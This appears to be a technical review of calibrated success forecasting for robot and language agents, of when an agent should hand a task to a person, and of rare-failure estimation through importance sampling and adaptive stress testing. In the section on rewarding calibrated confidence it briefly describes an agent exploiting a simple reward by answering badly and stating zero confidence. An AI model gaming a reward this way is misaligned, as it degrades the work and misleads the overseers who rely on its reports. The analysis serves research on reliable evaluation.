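In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) tested four of these models on LIBERO, a simulated set of household tasks such as opening a drawer or moving a bowl onto a plate. One of them, OpenVLA, represents each movement as seven numbers and assigns a probability to every possible value of each number. Before the robot's first movement, they averaged the probabilities of the seven chosen values and treated the average as the model's forecast of success.

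A policy can be sure of its next movement and still fail the task, so using that confidence to forecast task success requires testing. For OpenVLA and a similar model, expected calibration error (ECE) tended to be lower on sets of tasks where the robot succeeded more often. Two models that encode their movements in a more compressed form did not clearly show this pattern.

Zollo and Zemel propose two corrections. The first is a prompt ensemble. A language model rewrites the instruction in 20 ways, for example changing "pick up the coffee cup" to "grab the mug", and the forecast is the average confidence across them. The robot still acts on the original instruction. The ensemble reduced OpenVLA's ECE by up to about 40%, but the Brier score improved less, because averaging removes variation caused by the wording but adds little information about which runs will fail.

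The other correction rescales each of the seven numbers separately. Ordinary Platt scaling fits two constants, α and β, to runs with known outcomes and replaces a confidence c with σ(αc + β), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). The separate version is

forecast = (1/D) Σ σ(α_d p_d + β_d),

where D is the number of action dimensions and p_d the probability of the chosen option in dimension d. Suppose a robot has only a gripper and a wrist. In one run their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.61, and in another both are 0.80. The averages are equal, so ordinary scaling gives both runs the same forecast. Separate scaling can tell them apart if doubt about the wrist is a worse sign than doubt about the gripper. In the tests, it reduced ECE by almost 20% in some cases compared with ordinary scaling.

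Calibration improved until about halfway through a run, then levelled off or got worse. A robot that has knocked a bottle over may still assign high confidence to its next movement even though it can no longer complete the task. Zollo and Zemel ran all of these tests in simulation, mostly on tasks similar to the policies' training tasks.

### Learning from finished runs

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained success predictors on finished runs, using only action probabilities as input, and tested them on tasks not used in training. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

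| Policy and setting | Average action probability | Predictor trained on final outcomes | Predictor trained by temporal differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.364 | 0.206 | 0.197 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 0.532 | 0.152 | 0.107 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.218 | 0.158 | 0.141 |
| OpenVLA, real WidowX arm | 0.282 | 0.344 | 0.192 |
| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.294 | 0.243 | 0.228 |

Temporal-difference training, which moves each prediction toward the next one, gave the best score in every row. The gain was largest on the WidowX arm, where the predictor trained on final outcomes did worse than the raw average. On the Franka arm, half the recorded runs failed, so the score of 0.228 is only slightly better than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would get, and the AUROC was 0.57. A predictor that used the network's internal activity instead of the action probabilities did better, with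 a Brier score of 0.215 and an AUROC of 0.68.

These predictors worked on new tasks in a familiar setting, but not in a new setting. When Francis-Meretzki and colleagues applied OpenVLA's LIBERO predictor to the WidowX arm, its AUROC was 0.54 and its Brier score was 0.41. A predictor calibrated in simulation therefore may not work on a real robot, even one controlled by the same kind of policy.

### Forecasts on altered tasks

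*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) does not use action probabilities, because many newer VLAs produce continuous movements and have no such probabilities. Instead, it measures how similar a situation is to those in successful demonstrations. It assigns each step of each demonstration a random string of +1s and −1s, then trains a small network to predict the string from the VLA's internal activity.

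If a situation occurs n times in the demonstrations, the best prediction is the average of n random strings, and the expected square of each entry in that average is 1/n. This value is about 1 for a situation that occurred once and 0.01 for one that occurred 100 times, so a large value means the situation is rare. The network also receives the step number, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after a lift. Platt scaling, fitted to a small set of successful and failed runs, then converts the average or highest value so far into a probability of success.

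The table compares this method with three others on the standard LIBERO tasks, using a VLA called π0.5. AUROC here measures how well each forecast ranks failures above successes.

| Forecast | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the average success rate | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.50 |
| Logistic regression on internal activity | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.73 |
| DeepSVDD, distance from successful demonstrations | 0.057 | 0.096 | 0.57 |
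| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.88 |

VLAConf has the worst ECE and the best ranking, while the constant forecast has the best ECE and no ability to rank.

Huang and colleagues then used LIBERO-Pro and LIBERO-Plus, which change the objects, layout, camera, lighting, instruction wording and other conditions. OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA, succeeded in about 78% of standard runs, 50% of LIBERO-Pro runs and 34% of LIBERO-Plus runs. VLAConf's Brier scores during execution were 0.045 on LIBERO-Pro and 0.033 on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 0.165 and 0.175 for the prompt ensemble.

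Huang and colleagues refitted the Platt scaling to labelled runs from each altered suite before obtaining those apparently excellent scores. Nobody would have such runs after an unforeseen change. A forecaster that still predicted 78% success on average would overstate the success rate on LIBERO-Plus by 44 percentage points.

The timing of the readings may also have helped. Huang and colleagues take them halfway through each run, and a successful run ends when the robot succeeds. A success at step 120 therefore gets its reading at step 60, while a failure that runs to a 300-step limit gets its reading at step 150. The highest rarity value over 150 steps will tend to be larger than the highest over 60, even if the robot is doing equally well in both runs. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these results are retrospective.

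Forecasts made before the first movement don't have this problem, but they were much weaker. On LIBERO-Pro, VLAConf's Brier score before execution was 0.166 with OpenVLA-OFT, averaged over four kinds of change. Always forecasting the success rate for each kind of change would give almost the same score, 0.167.

The results on a real Franka arm were also weaker than the simulated ones. The arm placed a cup in 48 of 50 attempts, put a toy duck in a cooker in 43 of 53, and folded a towel in 24 of 48. VLAConf's Brier scores were 0.053, 0.155 and 0.271. Always forecasting each task's own success rate would have scored better, at 0.038, 0.153 and 0.25. The comparison slightly favours the constant forecast, because these rates are known only afterwards, but it gives no evidence that VLAConf's forecasts distinguished successful runs from failed ones within a task.

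### Tools that raise or lower confidence

Language agents can state their confidence in words or numbers. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied how tools affect this stated confidence in a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B. The model answered factual questions with or without a search tool, and maths problems with or without a tool that runs Python code. The table shows its average stated confidence on questions it got wrong in all three set-ups.

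| Questions | Tool | No tool | Tool, by prompting only | Tool, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Python | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Python | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Python | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues call search an evidence tool and the code interpreter a verification tool. They suggest that a search nearly always returns some text, often containing words from the question, and rarely gives any sign that the answer is wrong, whereas a faulty program may crash.

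That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because each tool was paired with a different kind of question. The benefit of code was also limited, since the model was still 87% to 89% confident on average when it was wrong.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Xuan and colleagues then trained search agents with rewards for both accuracy and calibration. Let q be the stated confidence and let y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A simple reward is

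R = y − λ(q − y)²,

where λ sets the weight of the calibration penalty. If λ is 1, a correct answer stated with zero confidence earns 1 − 1 = 0, and so does a wrong answer stated with zero confidence. An agent can therefore avoid any penalty by answering badly and saying so.

Their alternative keeps the rewards for right and wrong answers apart:

- a correct answer earns 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²), which is at least 1;
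- a wrong answer earns −β₂q², which is at most 0.

To find the best confidence to state, let p be the chance that the answer is correct. Setting the derivative of the expected reward to zero gives

q = pβ₁ / (pβ₁ + (1 − p)β₂).

If β₁ and β₂ are equal, this is p, so the reward favours calibrated confidence. If β₂ is twice β₁, an agent that is right half the time earns the most reward by stating a confidence of one third. The weights therefore affect calibration as well as the strength of the incentive.

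The table shows results on the NQ questions for the 3B model.

| Training reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and format only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Simple reward, λ = 1 | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.941 |
| Simple reward, λ = 1/3 | 44.5% | 0.307 | 0.677 |
| Separated reward | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.699 |

With λ = 1, the agent had by far the best ECE and AUROC but answered only about half as many questions correctly. The separated reward improved calibration without reducing accuracy, though an average gap of 30 percentage points between confidence and accuracy is still large.

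During training, the agents searched a fixed, local copy of Wikipedia from 2018. Xuan and colleagues then tested them with a live web search service on a different set of factual questions. The agents were still better calibrated than those trained without the calibration reward, and about as accurate. The improvement therefore carried over from a controlled simulation to a noisier real service, although the task was still to answer short factual questions. The same reward also reduced the maths agent's ECE from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500, but its ECE stayed above 0.5 on the harder AIME 2025 problems.

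### Forecasting success in a simulated household

The search agents gave their confidence in a finished answer. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a language agent, Qwen2.5-7B, to forecast at every step of a household task in ALFWorld whether it would eventually succeed. The agent wrote each action together with a number from 0 to 100 for its chance of success.

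Training used group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task. With six attempts per task, each step received the score

A = (Y − Ȳ) + (r − r̄),

where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if not, r is a reward for the stated confidence, and Ȳ and r̄ are averages over the group. The main part of r was 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the confidence. A forecast of 0.9 thus earns 0.99 if the attempt succeeds and 0.19 if it fails. Hathidara tried four versions of this reward, each with an extra term that discouraged the agent from giving every step the same extreme forecast or the same forecast as its group.

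| Measure | Before training | After training, range over four rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes that succeed | 20.1% | 18.9% to 20.3% |
| Average confidence, all steps | 0.475 | 0.082 to 0.163 |
| ECE, all steps | 0.419 | 0.053 to 0.115 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.044 to 0.054 |
| Brier score, first three steps | 0.229 | 0.137 to 0.157 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.737 to 0.790 |
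| Success among the most confident tenth of early steps | 49% | 56% to 66% |

Much of the improvement in calibration came from learning that success was rare. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful episodes, because failed episodes ran longer. Always forecasting a 5.7% chance of success would give an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.054. That Brier score is no worse than that of the weakest of the four trained agents and only 0.01 worse than that of the strongest.

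The first three steps are a fairer test because each episode contributes about equally. A constant forecast of 20.1% would score 0.161 on those steps, and all four trained agents did better. Their most confident early steps also led to success more often. For three of the four rewards, the 95% interval for that improvement excluded zero. An agent trained only to write its confidence in the correct format showed no such gain, so the calibration reward was probably responsible.

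Training mainly taught the agent which tasks it would fail. In one test before training, with sampling switched off, it forecast exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks. After training, its first forecasts had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.70. But it didn't become reliably better at telling successful from failed attempts at the same task, and none of the four agents met the criterion Hathidara had set for this in advance.

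The GRPO formula helps explain why. If all six attempts at a task fail, Y − Ȳ is zero, but attempts with lower confidence still get a higher r. Training therefore lowers the agent's confidence on that task from the first step, without showing it how a good attempt differs from a bad one. In TextWorld, another simulated text game, one of the rewards did improve the ranking of attempts at the same task during the first three steps.

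A separate experiment on recorded episodes showed that the same training can make another confidence signal, the entropy of the agent's word choices, unreliable. Entropy fell about sixfold. In TextWorld, a random step from a successful episode then had lower entropy than one from a failed episode only 40% of the time, so treating low entropy as confidence would have favored the failed episode more often than not. The agent's stated confidence ranked the episodes correctly 72% of the time, but a simple predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output reached 86%.

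### When should an agent hand over?

Suppose an agent can carry on or hand the task to a person. Let f be its probability of failure, L the cost of a failure and c the cost of help. If the person always succeeds, carrying on has an expected cost of fL and handing over costs c. The agent should hand over when

fL > c, or equivalently f > c/L.

If a robot breaks a $50 vase when it fails and help costs $5, it should ask for help when its probability of failure is above 10%. At 8%, continuing costs $4 on average, so the robot should continue. At 30%, continuing costs $15 on average, so it should hand over.

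If the helper can fail too, with probability g, handing over costs c + gL. The rule becomes

(f − g)L > c.

If the helper breaks the vase 6% of the time, the robot should carry on until its own failure probability exceeds 16%. The same rule applies to switching to a fallback controller, where g is the controller's failure probability and c includes any delay it causes. It also applies to asking the user a question, where g is the robot's failure probability after it gets the answer, so a question isn't worth asking if the answer wouldn't change the robot's plan.

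This rule needs calibrated probabilities. With the earlier predictor, whose readings are 0.9 and 0.5, the agent normally fails in 10% of the episodes at 0.9 and 50% of those at 0.5. After the shift, those rates rise to 50% and 80%. If help always works and costs $10, and a failure costs $50, the threshold for handing over is a 20% chance of failure. In 100 shifted episodes, an agent that still trusts the original readings hands over only the 20 at 0.5. It pays $200 for help and loses $2,000 to 40 failures among the 80 episodes it keeps. With corrected readings, it would hand over all 100 episodes and pay $1,000.

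To be useful, a warning must also come before the robot touches a fragile object, while a person still has time to step in. Zollo and Zemel suggest stopping the robot only if confidence is unusually low for that stage of the task and the gripper is close to an object. In one simulated run, confidence rose at first but dropped sharply before the arm touched a wine bottle, so the rule could have stopped the arm before it knocked the bottle over. In another, confidence started low but recovered while the arm was still clear of the bottle, and the run succeeded. Zollo and Zemel offer these runs as illustrations, and in a third the rule would have interrupted a run that succeeded.

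Francis-Meretzki and colleagues set their threshold from successful runs instead of costs. For each step, they choose a limit on the forecast chance of failure, so that a new successful run has a set probability, such as 90%, of staying within every limit. At most 10% of successful runs should then cause a false alarm, but there is no corresponding limit on missed failures. The guarantee requires new runs to come from the same conditions as the old ones.

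### What a little help did for a robot

Huang and colleagues tested handovers from π0.5 to an expert policy in 300 simulated runs of ten LIBERO tasks. When a run was flagged, the expert took over for up to four short sequences of movements and then returned control. Without help, π0.5 succeeded in 88.7% of runs. The table shows its success rate when about 10%, 20% or 30% of runs received help.

| How runs were chosen | About 10% helped | About 20% helped | About 30% helped |
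|---|---|---|---|
| VLAConf | 94.7% | 94.3% | 92.0% |
| DeepSVDD | 93.0% | 92.3% | 90.7% |
| Logistic regression | 90.7% | 90.3% | 92.0% |
| At a fixed time | 91.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% |
| At random | 89.7% | 90.3% | 89.0% |

When VLAConf chose 30 runs to hand over, successes rose from 266 to 284, so each handover prevented 0.6 failures on average. By the rule above, a handover was worthwhile if asking for help was less than 60% as bad as a failure. With 60 handovers there was one success fewer than with 30, so the extra 30 gave no benefit.

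More help wasn't always better. Helping in every run gave a success rate of 92.3%, although the expert succeeded 97.7% of the time when it did the whole task. The brief takeover may sometimes have left π0.5 in a position it couldn't continue from. Each success rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. Most of the differences between methods are within that margin, but VLAConf's gain over no help at the 10% level is larger.

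Huang and colleagues first recorded every run in full without help, then chose which runs to help by ranking them on the highest risk score each had reached. A live system would have to decide during the run, using a threshold fixed in advance, and the share of runs it flagged would vary with conditions. These results are therefore closer to an upper estimate of what VLAConf could do in practice.

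### When ranking is enough

If a person has time for a fixed number of cases, only the order of the agent's readings matters, because it determines which cases are handed over first. The poor calibration in the shifted example therefore makes no difference. Suppose help always works and is available for 20 episodes out of 100. Handing over the 20 episodes with a reading of 0.5 prevents 16 of the 56 failures, compared with about 11 for a random choice.

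Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, tested a score of this kind. It compares the internal activity of SmolVLA, a small VLA, in a new situation with its activity on the training demonstrations. With only one training example, the score would be almost exactly 1 − κ², where κ is the similarity between the new situation and that example, from 0 to 1. A close match would score near 0, a similarity of 0.5 would score 0.75, and something quite unfamiliar would score near 1. The full version compares the new situation with all the examples together. Fitting the score uses no information about success or failure, so a score of 0.75 doesn't mean a 75% chance of failure.

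Keller and colleagues ranked 500 starting situations by this score and passed the most uncertain ones to a stronger "supervisor" policy. The supervisor succeeded in about 80% of runs, compared with 24% for SmolVLA early in training and about 50% later. The researchers measured the benefit on a scale where 0 is a random choice and 1 is the best possible choice in hindsight. The two versions of their score reached 0.50 and 0.51, and the disagreement between two separately trained policies reached 0.48.

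A simple count of each task's training demonstrations reached 0.52. At the early stage, SmolVLA had no demonstrations for seven of the ten tasks and nearly always failed them, so any signal that identified those tasks did well. Within a single task, the best score reached only 0.11, partly because repeated runs from the same starting position often ended differently.

Ranking within tasks worked better when Keller and colleagues altered the inputs, for example by blacking out the wrist camera or rewording the instruction. One version of their score then reached 0.46, compared with 0.40 for the two-policy ensemble. The supervisor had trained on the same kinds of alteration, so it often did well in cases that confused SmolVLA. With the wrist camera blacked out, it succeeded 50% of the time and SmolVLA never did. But when something blocked the view of the target object, the supervisor did nine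 percentage points worse than SmolVLA. Because f − g is negative there, handing over those cases would lower the success rate however uncertain SmolVLA was.

A robot can also request training data when it is uncertain. In another experiment, SmolVLA made 75 requests for demonstrations. Its final success rate was 65.7% when the requests followed one version of the score and 54.7% when they were random. Adding a demonstration lowers the score for that situation, so the score-guided requests never repeated. Only about 46 of the random requests produced new demonstrations, which may account for much of the difference.

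### When better calibration changes nothing

Training made the ALFWorld agent's forecasts much better calibrated, but no more useful for deciding which tasks to attempt. Hathidara ranked whole tasks by the agent's average confidence in its first three steps and calculated the success rate if the agent attempted only the top half. The rate was 36.2% before training and between 34.9% and 36.2% after training, depending on which of the four rewards was used. The untrained agent could already rank tasks fairly well after a few steps, and lowering its forecasts toward the true success rate didn't improve the ranking.

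Calibration may also make no difference when the agent weighs the downside of asking for help against that of failing. Suppose asking for help is 20% as bad as a failure, so the agent should hand over whenever its chance of failure exceeds 20%. Before training, its average confidence is 0.475, which means a forecast failure chance of 52.5%. After training, the forecast is 84% to 92%. Both exceed 20%, so the agent hands over either way. Even among the tenth of early steps where it was most confident, at least a third led to failure, so calibrated forecasts would rarely justify carrying on.

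If asking for help is instead 70% as bad as failing, the same improvement changes the decision. Based on their average forecasts, the untrained agent should carry on and the trained agent should hand over. The value of better calibration therefore depends on how many forecasts it moves across the threshold, which an operator can't work out from the ECE or the Brier score alone.

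## How often would the failures found by a search occur?

The rule for handing over depends on the agent's chance of failure, which is hard to measure when failures are rare. A search finds failures much faster than ordinary testing, but the number it finds is a poor guide to how often they would happen in normal use. Searching also distorts measured calibration.

### Why random testing misses rare failures

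Suppose an agent fails with probability p, and a tester runs N ordinary episodes. The number of failures averages Np, with a standard deviation of √(Np(1 − p)). Dividing the standard deviation by the average gives the relative standard error of the estimated failure rate,

√((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np) when p is small.

For an error of 10%, Np must be 100, so the tester needs to see about 100 failures. If the agent fails once in 10,000 episodes, seeing that many takes about a million episodes. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) states the same rule more generally: a failure probability of about 10⁻ʳ requires 10ʳ⁺² runs.

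Even a single failure can take many episodes to appear. If p is the chance of failure per episode, the chance of seeing no failures in N episodes is (1 − p)ᴺ. For this agent, that is 37% after 10,000 episodes. Reaching a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure takes about 30,000 episodes.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) sped up testing with a failure predictor, which estimates the probability of failure from an episode's starting conditions. Like a success predictor, it needs examples of failure, which a reliable agent rarely produces. After training on about 300,000 episodes, one of their agents, a simulated humanoid, typically failed once in 110,000 episodes.

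They therefore used failures from weaker versions of the same agent. Agents fail more often earlier in training, and the training run had already produced those episodes, so no extra runs were needed. They trained the predictor on the later part of this record. Its inputs were the starting conditions, how far training had progressed and how much random exploration the agent was doing.

This works only if the finished agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures. The predictor needs good discrimination but not good calibration, because it would still pick the same starting conditions if its probabilities were all too high by the same factor.

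To find a failure, Uesato and colleagues drew 1,000 or 10,000 starting conditions from the normal range, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. They tested two tasks. In one, an agent drove a car in the racing simulator TORCS. The starting condition was the shape of the track, and a failure was any collision with a wall. In the other, the humanoid started in a given pose and failed if it fell. The first four rows of the table are medians over five agents.

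| Cost | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Time to find one failure, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time to find one failure, with the predictor | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

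The median agent needed 198 times fewer episodes for driving and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. Including the time to train the predictor, which was 5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for the humanoid, the time savings were 27-fold and 61-fold.

A simpler search reran the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. For the humanoid, it typically needed 10,000 episodes to find a failure. For one agent it found none, because the agent had learned to handle those starts but still had other weaknesses.

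The predictor also helped to choose between agents. Among 50 versions of the humanoid saved during training, 36 never failed in random testing, so those tests couldn't show which of them was most reliable. The version chosen with the predictor's help was over three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. It wasn't the latest version, since reliability rose and fell during training.

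### Weighting failures by how common they are

The last two rows of the table concern the failure rate, which a search can't give directly because it favours dangerous conditions. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving less weight to scenarios that the test made more common. Let p(x) be the natural probability of scenario x and q(x) its probability in the test. After n test episodes, the estimated failure rate is

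P̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)cᵢ, with w(x) = p(x)/q(x),

where cᵢ is 1 if episode i fails and 0 if it doesn't. If a scenario is 1,000 times as common in the test as in normal use, each failure in it counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as the test can produce every scenario in which the agent might fail, because q cancels:

Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · f(x) = Σ p(x)f(x),

where f(x) is the agent's chance of failure in scenario x.

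Uesato and colleagues prove that the estimate varies least if q(x) is proportional to p(x)√f(x). In practice, they drew a normal start and ran it with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk. A start with a predicted risk of 1% had a 10% chance of being run, and one with a predicted risk of 0.01% had a 1% chance. The table gives how many episodes the estimate needs to fall within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. This standard is loose, because an agent that fails once in 110,000 episodes could appear to fail once in 330,000 or once in 37,000.

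An estimate can be right on average and still badly wrong in almost every test. Suppose an agent always fails in two kinds of scenario, A and B, each with a natural probability of 0.0001, and never fails otherwise, so its true failure rate is 0.0002. A search has found A but not B, so its test produces A half the time and B with a probability of 0.00001. The weight is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 for A and 0.0001/0.00001 = 10 for B.

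In 1,000 test episodes there will be about 500 failures of kind A, which contribute 500 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.0001 to the estimate. There is a 99% chance that B never appears. In that case the tester reports about half the true rate, with a standard error of only 3%, because every failure of kind A adds the same amount to the estimate. If B appears once, it adds 10/1,000 = 0.01, and the estimate is about 50 times too high.

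*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same danger in estimating how often language models produce rare outputs. One remedy is to draw some test scenarios from the natural distribution. If half do, no weight can exceed 2. In the example, a single B would then make the estimate about 10 times too high instead of 50 times, but there would still be a 95% chance of missing B.

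Uesato and colleagues could rule out a large error of this kind because they had measured the true rates with 5 million random episodes for driving and 20 million for the humanoid. A tester who needs importance sampling usually can't run that many. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside importance sampling and using the estimate from the random tests if they find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing.

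Other methods adjust q as results come in. One, from *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025), accurately estimated failure probabilities from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁵ in numerical examples. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator whose error guarantee holds for a limited number of samples. Adaptive methods often need a measure of how close each run came to failing, and Uesato and colleagues expected them to do poorly on tasks where the only signal is whether the agent failed.

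### Looking for the most likely failure

Someone trying to fix an agent may want to know which failure is most likely before knowing the overall rate. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that a simulator can nearly always produce some failure. An oncoming car, for example, can swerve across the road too late for anyone to avoid it. Their method looks for the sequence of disturbances x₁, x₂, … with the highest probability,

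p(x₁|s₁) × p(x₂|s₂) × …,

among those that end in failure, where s₁, s₂, … are the states of the simulation.

An adversary trained by reinforcement learning chooses the disturbances. At each step its reward is log p(x|s), the log-probability of disturbance x in state s, so the rewards add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability. At the end it gets a bonus if the agent failed, or a penalty that grows with how far the agent was from failing. With a large enough bonus, the adversary's best strategy is to find the most probable sequence of disturbances that causes a failure. If either would cause a failure, one gust with a probability of 1 in 1,000 earns more reward than five independent gusts of 1 in 20 each, which together have a probability of 1 in 3.2 million.

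Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions, by using the method to find likely near-collisions between simulated aircraft. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to cars and found that deep reinforcement learning discovered more likely failures than tree search did, and did so more efficiently.

A search for the single most likely failure can miss the most common kind of failure. Suppose one kind can happen in only one way, with a probability of one in a million, while another can happen in 1,000 ways, each with a probability of one in ten million. The second kind is 100 times as common, but the search would return the first.

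*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied adaptive stress testing to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. The tests added errors to the truck's estimate of a nearby vehicle's position. Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs, while errors chosen by the trained adversary caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs. A second method, which learns to generate a varied set of harmful errors, caused collisions in 3.1% of runs.

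The adversary was better at causing collisions, but the errors it used were much less likely. The logarithm of the errors' probability averaged −2,870 for the adversary and −1,491 for the second method. These logarithms are summed over each run, so they depend on how long the run lasted and don't give an exact ratio between the probabilities. Neither success rate is an estimate of how often the truck would crash. Warner and colleagues also set the size of the errors from a safety requirement instead of measuring a real sensor, so the probabilities describe the worst sensor that the requirement allows.

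### Traffic that is mostly natural

An episode's weight is the product of p/q over all its steps. If a search doubles the probability of each of 20 manoeuvres in an episode, the weight is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. In long episodes, the weights can vary so widely that a few episodes dominate the estimate.

*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) limits this problem by changing as little as possible. The other vehicles on the simulated highway normally choose each manoeuvre as often as recorded human drivers did. The simulator multiplies the natural probability of each possible manoeuvre by the estimated chance that it will lead to a crash with the car under test, then adds up the results for each vehicle. It makes dangerous manoeuvres more likely only for the vehicle with the highest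 total, and only while that total is above a threshold. This altered less than 2% of nearby vehicles' manoeuvres, and p/q is 1 for the rest.

The product excludes manoeuvres that no recorded driver made, however dangerous they would be. *Multimodal Safety-Critical Scenarios Generation for Decision-Making Algorithms Evaluation* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2020) instead adds a multiple of a scenario's likelihood in real traffic to its risk. Its generator shifted toward realistic cyclist movements, but with a sum, a very dangerous scenario can score highly even if it almost never happens.

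Feng and colleagues tested one driver built from standard traffic models and another trained by reinforcement learning. Each test covered 400 metres, and they repeated the tests until the margin of error fell to 30% of the estimated accident rate.

| | Driver from traffic models | Driver trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per accident in natural traffic | 513,000 | 1.54 million |
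| Tests needed in natural traffic | 43.9 million | 141 million |
| Tests needed in adjusted traffic | 87,400 | 23,200 |
| Approximate saving | 500-fold | 6,000-fold |

In the adjusted traffic, the trained driver had an accident in 4.6% of tests, about 285,000 times its natural rate. After weighting, the rate for each of five accident types matched the natural rate within the margin of error.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the approach to test Autoware, an open-source driving system, on simulated city streets. It estimated one crash per 332 miles, based on about 3,500 laps. Human drivers average one per 333,000 miles. Autoware received the exact positions of other road users, so the estimate leaves out mistakes in interpreting sensor data.

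In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that their simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the real data. They tuned the frequency of simulated human errors to match crash statistics, so the agreement shows that the tuning worked but isn't an independent test of the simulator.

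### When a search keeps only the failures

Suppose a lander forecasts a 99% chance of success before each of 20,000 ordinary flights, and 19,800 of them succeed. Its forecasts are calibrated, but they look badly wrong if a search keeps only the 200 failures.

On those 200 flights, the expected calibration error is 0.99 and the Brier score is 0.98, both close to the worst possible. Over all 20,000 flights, they are 0 and 0.0099. Only a forecast of zero probability of success would look calibrated on the 200 failures, even if some of the crashes came from gusts nobody could have predicted.

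Calibration belongs to an agent together with a distribution of scenarios, D. If f is the forecast and Y is 1 for success, the agent is calibrated when

P_D(Y = 1 | f = v) = v

for every value v that it forecasts. A search replaces D with another distribution, even if it picks scenarios before running them and keeps every result.

The proportion of failures in a search also depends on the search method. *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) used two methods to look for crashes in a line of simulated cars with adaptive cruise control. In 1,000 samples, the first found about 528 failures and the second about 104. If the cruise control had forecast a 99% chance of safety each time, it would have looked far more overconfident in the first search than in the second.

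### Failures that form a class

Failures found by a search can reveal real overconfidence in particular conditions, and are not always an effect of selection. Suppose that 40 of the lander's 200 failures in 20,000 flights happened on steep ground, and that it never landed safely there. On the other 19,960 flights it crashed 160 times, so it succeeded 99.2% of the time. The lander's 99% forecast is still calibrated over all its flights, but it is 99 percentage points too high on steep ground.

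Someone choosing the landing sites could make this error more frequent by picking more steep ones. If 10% of sites were steep instead of 0.2%, the lander would succeed on only 89% of its flights while still forecasting 99%. In a real case, KataGo was overconfident in games with a ring of stones, and its opponents could create these rings whenever they liked.

This criticism is fair only if the class can be recognised before the outcome. "Flights that ended in a crash" has a success rate of zero by definition, and "flights hit by a violent gust in the last second" may be impossible to identify when the agent makes its forecast. The slope of the ground, however, could be measured by a sensor before landing. A class suggested by a set of failures also needs testing on new flights, because anyone who searches through 200 crashes for long enough will find a feature that many of them share.

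### Checking the failures

Rerunning each scenario with fresh random numbers shows whether its failure was bad luck or a persistent weakness. The tester keeps the conditions that define the scenario, such as the slope and the starting speed, and redraws everything else, such as the gusts. If each of the lander's 200 failures were rerun 50 times, the lander would crash in all 2,000 flights at the 40 steep sites. If the other 160 crashes were just bad luck, it would crash in only about 64 of the 8,000 flights in those scenarios. The original crash shouldn't count toward these rates, because it is the reason the scenario was selected.

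A few reruns aren't enough to show how often a failure would occur. In a separate test of predefined situations, Liu and colleagues ran each case three times and counted it as a failure if any run ended in a collision. If a case leads to a collision 20% of the time, three runs will miss it about half the time. In a simulator with no randomness, reruns add no information because the same conditions always give the same result.

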